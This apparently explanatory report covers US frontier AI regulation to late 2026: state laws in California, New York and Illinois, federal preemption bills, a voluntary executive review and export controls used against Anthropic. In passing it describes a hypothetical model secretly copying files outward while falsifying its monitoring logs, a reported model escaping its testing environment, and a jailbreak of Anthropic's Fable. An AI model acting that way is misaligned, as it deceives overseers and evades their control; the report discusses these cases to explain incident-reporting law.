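# Government regulation of frontier AI in the United States, and what governments can do that companies cannot

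## What is frontier AI regulation, and who could make the rules?

Frontier AI regulation means the rules on how companies build, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only a handful of companies build these models, because few can afford to train them. In the United States at the end of 2026, the binding rules written specifically for these models come from three state legislatures. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the subject, and President Donald Trump has relied mainly on a voluntary review of new models and on promises from the companies.

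### From training to release

To train a frontier model, a developer passes a vast collection of text, computer code and images through a data center full of specialized chips, which adjust billions of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the finished model turns an input into an output. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. It tests the result, usually lets its own staff use the model for a while, and then releases it, either by offering it as a service running on the developer's machines or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

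Lawmakers define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Under California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, and the model must be a "foundation model", meaning one that is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and can be adapted to many tasks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has started to, so a company can have duties before its model is finished. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois use the same computation and revenue thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois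 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

A government could regulate frontier AI at any step from training to release. Officials could require companies to give notice before training starts or to disclose the location of the largest clusters of chips. After training, they could require tests, ask how the company is using the model internally, and demand a report or a permit before release. They could also collect accident reports after release. California's legislators regulated several of these steps, including internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff may be using.

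Early in a model's development, nobody knows what it will be able to do, so a rule at that stage has to rely on a crude proxy such as computing power. By the time of release there are test results to go on, but employees may have been using the model for weeks or months, and some dangers can arise before the public has access. For example, a model can escape its developer's control while it is still being used only inside the company. A rule that starts at deployment misses everything before it, so the legal meaning of "deploy" matters more than it seems to. In California it means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and lending it to an outside tester does not count.

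### Which harms these laws address

Frontier laws deal with a short list of disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which Davis Wright Tremaine call virtually identical to the ones in New York and Illinois, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to come about in one of these ways:

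- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording leaves a good deal out. Information that the public could already find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government. On a plain reading, a criminal who directs a model through a cyberattack step by step also falls outside the second item, because a human is supervising. (Ordinary computer-crime law covers that person.)

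Other laws handle everyday harms to consumers, such as deepfakes, invasions of privacy, biased hiring software and chatbots that give children dangerous advice. The "single incident" test in California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes many of these harms. If AI systems ran a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but they would not count as a catastrophic risk unless a court treated the frauds as one incident. A defrauded customer can at least sue or complain to a regulator, but compensation is worth little after a pandemic or a collapsed power grid. This is the main argument for rules that apply before harm occurs.

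### The kinds of legal instrument

News coverage tends to run together several things that have quite different force. An "AI rule" may be any of the following.

| Instrument | Who can make it | Can it compel a company? | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both chambers over a veto | Yes, nationwide | A later statute, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
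| Agency rule | A federal agency, within powers that a statute gives it | Yes | The agency itself, Congress or a court |
| Executive order | The president | Only through powers the president already holds, usually from a statute | Any later president, Congress or a court |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies, with the government or with one another | No | Any party that walks away |
| State law | A state legislature and governor | Yes, for companies within the state's reach | The state, a court, or Congress through preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter) |
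| Court judgment | A judge, once somebody sues | Yes, for the parties to the case | A higher court; for future cases, a change in the law |

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. The agencies can then give instructions to companies only if Congress has already allowed it. In a 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden required reports from AI developers by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense. In the same order, he used a second statute, on economic emergencies, to direct the Commerce Department to propose regulations for cloud-computing companies with foreign customers. Without a statute of this kind, officials could have asked for the information, but the companies could have declined.

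Voluntary agreements have a longer record in this field than binding rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public disclosure of the testing. In September 2026, Trump and six companies announced a broader accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

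Unlike other rule-makers, courts must wait for someone to bring a case, whether that is an AI company or people suing one. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to overturn a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department intervened, according to lawyers at Pillsbury. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs reject in advance the defense that the AI system acted autonomously.

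### The record to the end of 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its most concrete demand on developers was a reporting requirement. The Commerce Department was to require any company training a powerful "dual-use" model, or showing an intent to train one, to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Owners of very large computing clusters, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, also had to report. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds,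 or about twelve days.

The reporting section was meant to let officials know what was coming, and it didn't stop companies from training or releasing anything. Trump rescinded the whole order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and three days later signed another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order because state legislators had started using it.

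By then, California had already tried something stronger. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models, and the companies that sold them computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), companies would have needed the ability to switch off models under their direct control and would have faced a form of liability. Much of the industry, including OpenAI, fought the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

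Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used, so it would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model but none to a small model making critical decisions about people. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

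But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He treated everyday harms as a separate task, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous thirty days.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it too picks out models by the computation used to train them. The law's findings reflect his point, stating that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and the law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year. SB 53 kept a size threshold but dropped most of what SB 1047 would have required of the companies above it, and is largely about publishing safety plans and reporting problems. This makes the veto harder to interpret,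 because the documents fit two explanations. The threshold may never have been Newsom's decisive objection, or he may have been content once an expert group he had convened after the veto had reported.

In December 2025, Trump turned his attention to the states and signed an order calling for one national approach to AI (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Justice Department later intervened in the Colorado case.

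### The position in December 2026

Three states now have frontier AI laws. Illinois joined California and New York on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law and New York's amended law both take effect on January 1, 2027.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking ability, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one such model. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name reflects an order, described in the White House's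 *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.

The September accord originally had no dates, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have now agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

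Congress has considered many AI bills but enacted none. Members had introduced dozens by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge three current proposals to be serious attempts at frontier regulation: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft) and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

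The new Congress may be friendlier to such bills. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027 (MPR News, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, 2026). They will hold at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). Senate Democrats are already debating how to put guardrails in place quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee for that purpose (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

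Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation in the fall. If he vetoes a bill and everyone votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. On the current count, the Democrats would need up to 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican members of the House. So the new majority can pass a frontier AI bill but may be unable to make it law without the president. In 2024, Newsom needed only to sign a frontier AI bill for it to become law, and he chose not to.

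## What do the states require, and should Washington override them?

From January 1, 2027, companies that build frontier models will have to comply with laws in California, New York and Illinois. The three statutes share most of their wording, which makes it easier to comply with all of them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes a single "core regulatory template", and New York's legislators copied, almost word for word, California's finding that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Much of the argument over whether Congress should override these laws is about what the states might pass next.

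### One template, three statutes

The main duty applies to large frontier developers, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company would treat a model as dangerous, the precautions it takes when a model reaches one, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

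Legislators let companies set the thresholds. In California and Illinois, a developer's framework has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company could arguably satisfy California's requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it doesn't use any.

A company that violates its own published framework breaks the law. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. A company can also drop a promise if it publishes the new version of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

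Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. Smaller developers have to report little more than the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. California also collects summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois require them too.

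The differences show up when one compares AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's colleges is exempt | Same thresholds |
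| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | At or before each release | Same | Same, with large developers' risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
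| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle safety incidents | None | Yes, for staff who handle safety incidents |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial-services office handles disclosure statements | Attorney general; the emergency management agency handles disclosure statements |
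| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, apart from the 2028 duties |

New York's law started out tougher. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law closely tracks California's SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. It has lower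 fines and omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

California had already made the same shift, from the stricter SB 1047, which failed, to the milder SB 53, which passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed and that the ones that passed are modest and close to what companies already do.

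New York and Illinois nevertheless went further than California by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the developer's offices, its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. The developer must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. This resembles a license, but neither statute requires an official to judge the model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

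New York's legislators also gave the new office power to write regulations, including further reporting requirements, so the state can add requirements without another legislative vote. In Illinois, the outside auditor mainly checks whether the company complied with the framework and transparency rules, rather than whether its models are safe.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose a large developer's engineers are using a new model inside the company. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, one of them discovers that the model has been copying files to an outside server while falsifying the logs her team uses to monitor it. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this.

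All three laws have a category of "critical safety incident" that fits this case. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The company is the first to judge whether the falsified logs demonstrate such an increase, and the deadlines depend on its judgment.

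In Illinois, the company must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the logs are enough to support that belief, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. New York's law lets the 72 hours run from that point "or" from a "determination" that an incident has occurred. If the company's safety team didn't make that determination until noon on Wednesday, its lawyers could argue that the report wasn't due until noon on Saturday. California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters, could be the last to receive a report, because it allows 15 days from discovery, which runs to March 16.

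In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if somebody might get hurt. For example, if the company learns that the model has been sending commands to a chemical plant and that workers there are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours from then to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The ordinary report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain statement of what happened. The same text would suffice for all four recipients: California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's financial-services office, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general.

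None of the three laws directly requires the company to switch the model off, warn its customers or tell the public. If the company has promised in its framework to suspend a model that behaves this way, California or New York could sue it for breaking that promise. Illinois could not do so until 2028, when the framework requirement in its law takes effect.

If the managers decide to say nothing, the engineer could go to the attorney general of California or Illinois. The company could not lawfully punish her for it if her job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A colleague in marketing who saw the same logs would have to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so anyone relying on New York law would also need to use general whistleblower law.

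The company would face fines of at most $1 million in each state for the missing report, or $3 million in total, if it had no earlier violations. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million line and a far smaller share for the leading ones. Frontier developers below that line have the same duty to report, but all three penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so the acts as written set no fine for smaller companies that fail to report.

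The bigger gap is in the definition of an incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the country's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the company would, on a plain reading, have nothing to report. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. Under the state definitions, an escape like that is reportable only if it injures someone, involves the kind of deception described above, or has already led to a catastrophe.

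Outsiders can't yet tell how often companies have used California's reporting system. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The public will get only anonymized totals in yearly reports, which begin on January 1, 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. A lawsuit by an attorney general would be public, but the agency could receive dozens of reports without any visible result.

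The published frameworks are the exception. Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* describes a framework OpenAI published in 2026 that matches the company's internal practices to the requirements of SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. This is some evidence that the law has changed what companies write, but it is harder to tell whether it has changed what they do, because legislators modeled it on existing practice.

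### How Congress moved from a moratorium to a floor

Congress can preempt state law with a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more, as many do with the minimum wage. A federal ceiling bars states from going beyond the federal rule, as Congress has done with airline fares since 1978, when it barred states from regulating them. If Congress set a floor requiring frontier developers to report incidents within ten days, California's deadline would drop from 15 days to ten, and companies would still have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. If the ten-day rule were a ceiling, the 72-hour deadlines would disappear.

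The first serious attempt at AI preemption came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without any federal rules to replace them. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates senators' support for state AI laws, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief backer in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were again seeking support for similar language.

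Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge them in court. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits and pressure, such as threats to withhold federal broadband money. It had little immediate effect on state politicians. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted, and by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

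The Justice Department did join one case, xAI's suit against Colorado. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from late October 2026, presents Colorado as the test case for the whole dispute. But it is an odd test for frontier regulation because Colorado's law deals with algorithmic discrimination. A victory for xAI would not by itself undo any duty in SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. It would mainly show which of the task force's arguments judges find persuasive.

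Serious federal rules became part of the proposed bargain on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published its own proposal for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The 269-page draft bill would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a basis in statute, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* explains. In return, the states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years.

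Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development but let them regulate its use. The two can be hard to separate. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage suicide, the rule would govern use, but a company might be able to obey it only by retraining its model, and its lawyers could then argue that the rule governs development. This may be why Tech Times described the same clause as a freeze on consumer protection.

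House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and state legislators wrote a letter opposing it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but judged that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which kept the frontier rules and dropped much of the rest. Its preemption clause also covered fewer subjects, a change that Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed in a statement on Capitol Releases. But the remaining subject was the one on which the three states had legislated. The sponsors' summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the bill would displace, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

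Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act would probably have protected the states' residents better on incidents, but it would not have done so on whistleblowing. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of weights and loss of control with no mention of injury, so it would fill the gap in the state laws. According to the LessWrong essay, however, the earlier draft had strong protections for employees and the FRONTIER Act had none. If the bill displaced the California and Illinois statutes entirely, safety staff would lose their existing rights without gaining any new ones.

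The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but agencies often miss such deadlines. If a state duty lapsed before the federal rules were ready, companies would be subject to neither in the meantime.

By November, the leading proposals in the House had gone, in about a year and a half, from banning state rules without replacing them to adding federal rules on top of them. The revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep stronger laws, and so would the plan that Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

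### What a court could do

If Congress does nothing, opponents of the state laws can still challenge them in court. The main arguments listed in the December 2025 order are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt it. The second argument is weak against the frontier laws because there are hardly any federal regulations on frontier AI that could preempt them.

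The other line relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that this limits what states can do even where Congress has not legislated. A state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state rivals, or burden interstate trade in a way that is clearly excessive relative to the local benefit.

Opponents often add that a state may not regulate what happens outside its borders. The Supreme Court largely rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The justices refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects elsewhere, but they disagreed about how judges should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

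The three frontier laws look fairly safe by that standard. They treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and most of what they require is paperwork. New York's lawmakers also limited their act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks may help against legal challenges. A cautious state lawyer might not rely too heavily on that clause, since almost any model that New Yorkers can reach over the internet arguably operates there in part. A law that required developers to get one state's permission before releasing a model would be far more vulnerable to challenge, because a company can't easily release a model in 49 states and withhold it from the other.

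A judge who did find a violation could block one provision and leave the rest, and the California and New York laws have clauses that provide for this. The ruling might apply only in part of the country, because California, New York, Illinois and Colorado are in different federal appeals circuits, and a decision in one does not bind the others. A company that wants a single national answer could litigate for years and get different answers in different circuits.

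Congress can either override state laws or allow them. Its power to do so is not in much doubt, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) opens with a reference to "interstate and foreign commerce". The dormant Commerce Clause is a default rule for when Congress has not decided the question, so a federal statute that clearly authorized stricter state laws would remove this ground for challenging them.

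### Whether three similar laws make a patchwork

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* gives preventing "a patchwork of state regulations" as a reason for the bill. "Patchwork" is a fair description of state AI law in general, because states have passed quite different rules on hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots, but it is mostly wrong so far for frontier safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three frontier safety laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. No duty in one state forces a company to break the law in another, so a company can obey all three laws by following the strictest version of each rule. It can write one framework in the detail New York requires, report every incident within 72 hours, renew its disclosure statements every year and hire the auditor that Illinois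 requires.

The states have also reduced the overlap with any future federal rules. California and New York may accept an incident report that meets an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois will accept federal compliance for its whole act if the federal rules include comparable audits. A federal floor therefore need not mean doing everything twice. (California and Illinois do believe in uniformity within their own borders, and both stop their cities from writing frontier rules.)

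The better argument for a national rule is that the three state laws, though similar now, could diverge. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, California must reconsider its definitions every year, and the three attorneys general may interpret the same sentence differently. A fourth state might pass a ban instead of a reporting requirement. Since developers normally offer one model to the whole country, the strictest state would then set the rule for everyone, including voters in other states who had no say in it. Companies would also have to track bills in dozens of legislatures, which costs money even when the bills fail.

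Some state politicians want their laws to influence national policy. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, described SB 315 as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework". This approach is sometimes called reverse federalism because the rule starts with the states instead of Congress. A few large states copy one another until their rule works as a national one, and Congress may eventually adopt it. This gets around a deadlocked Congress, but it leaves two or three states making national policy without the federal government's classified intelligence or technical staff.

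I don't think state laws work well as experiments here, though their defenders usually call them that and CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy". An experiment needs one group that gets the treatment and another that doesn't, but all three states are regulating the same handful of companies. If Illinois's audits made OpenAI more careful, OpenAI would be more careful in Ohio too, and nobody could show the effect by comparing the states. The states can test whether a rule is workable, for example whether enough qualified auditors exist, or whether an emergency agency can do anything useful with an incident report.

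The stronger argument is that state laws provide insurance against federal inaction or reversal. Biden's reporting requirement ended on the first day of the next presidency, and SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026 while Congress enacted nothing. Three attorneys general can sue, so a developer doesn't escape scrutiny if one of them loses interest. Even Governor JB Pritzker said, when he signed SB 315, that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". Relying on state laws as insurance has few drawbacks as long as they stay similar, but more as they diverge.

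Overriding state laws is hard to justify until there is a federal law that matches them on deadlines, audits and whistleblowers. The federal rules would also need to be in force before the state duties ended. The July version of the FRONTIER Act only partly met these conditions.

A floor avoids the problem but may be harder to pass. The sponsors can offer companies and Republican members preemption in return for new federal duties, and with a floor they would lose that offer. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A bill that set a floor would then go to Trump, who has spent a year trying to get rid of the state AI laws it would leave in place.

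## What can the president do without a new law?

Trump opposes new laws on frontier AI, but in June 2026 his administration used an export control statute to force a leading developer to take its best models offline. None of the three states has gone that far. Three months earlier, the administration had used procurement law against the same company. Older statutes like these give officials a good deal of power over a single developer at short notice, and it is hard for anyone else to predict when they will use it.

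### The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409

The administration's official policy on new models is much gentler. Most of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is about defending the government's own computers and other important systems from hackers. The part on new models is a single section. As the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lays it out, the process has four steps:

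1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold for the models that worry them.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold. If so, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
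4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer gives a model to the government on October 1 and officials use the full period, the partners would get it on October 31. The public would get it some time after that, because the order sets no time limit on the partner stage.

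The order also selects models by their hacking ability, while the state laws go by the amount of computation used in training. The order could therefore cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and exclude a much larger one. Developers can't look up the threshold because it is classified, though officials may share their assessments with them.

Every step depends on the developer's consent. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also rules out any legal right under the order, so a company that thought the NSA had treated it unfairly could not sue to enforce the process.

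Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the details. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10, and no public version seems to have appeared since. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for its release, partly because the preview mostly excluded open-source developers.

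### How export controls took Fable and Mythos offline

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the order's first test case.

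Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick backed it with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

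Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, Americans included.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The department usually writes public rules, but it can also privately notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license for certain transactions. Officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes, but a letter covering all foreigners was new.

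The legal theory was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies", and the other covers items that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the software itself stayed where it was, as Anthropic's weights had. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

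Lutnick signed the letter, but it is less clear who else took part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary license applications. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that CAISI was responsible for assessing models.

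The government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that happened on June 12. A senior official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable users Mythos's full hacking abilities. The official said Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the government's request to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

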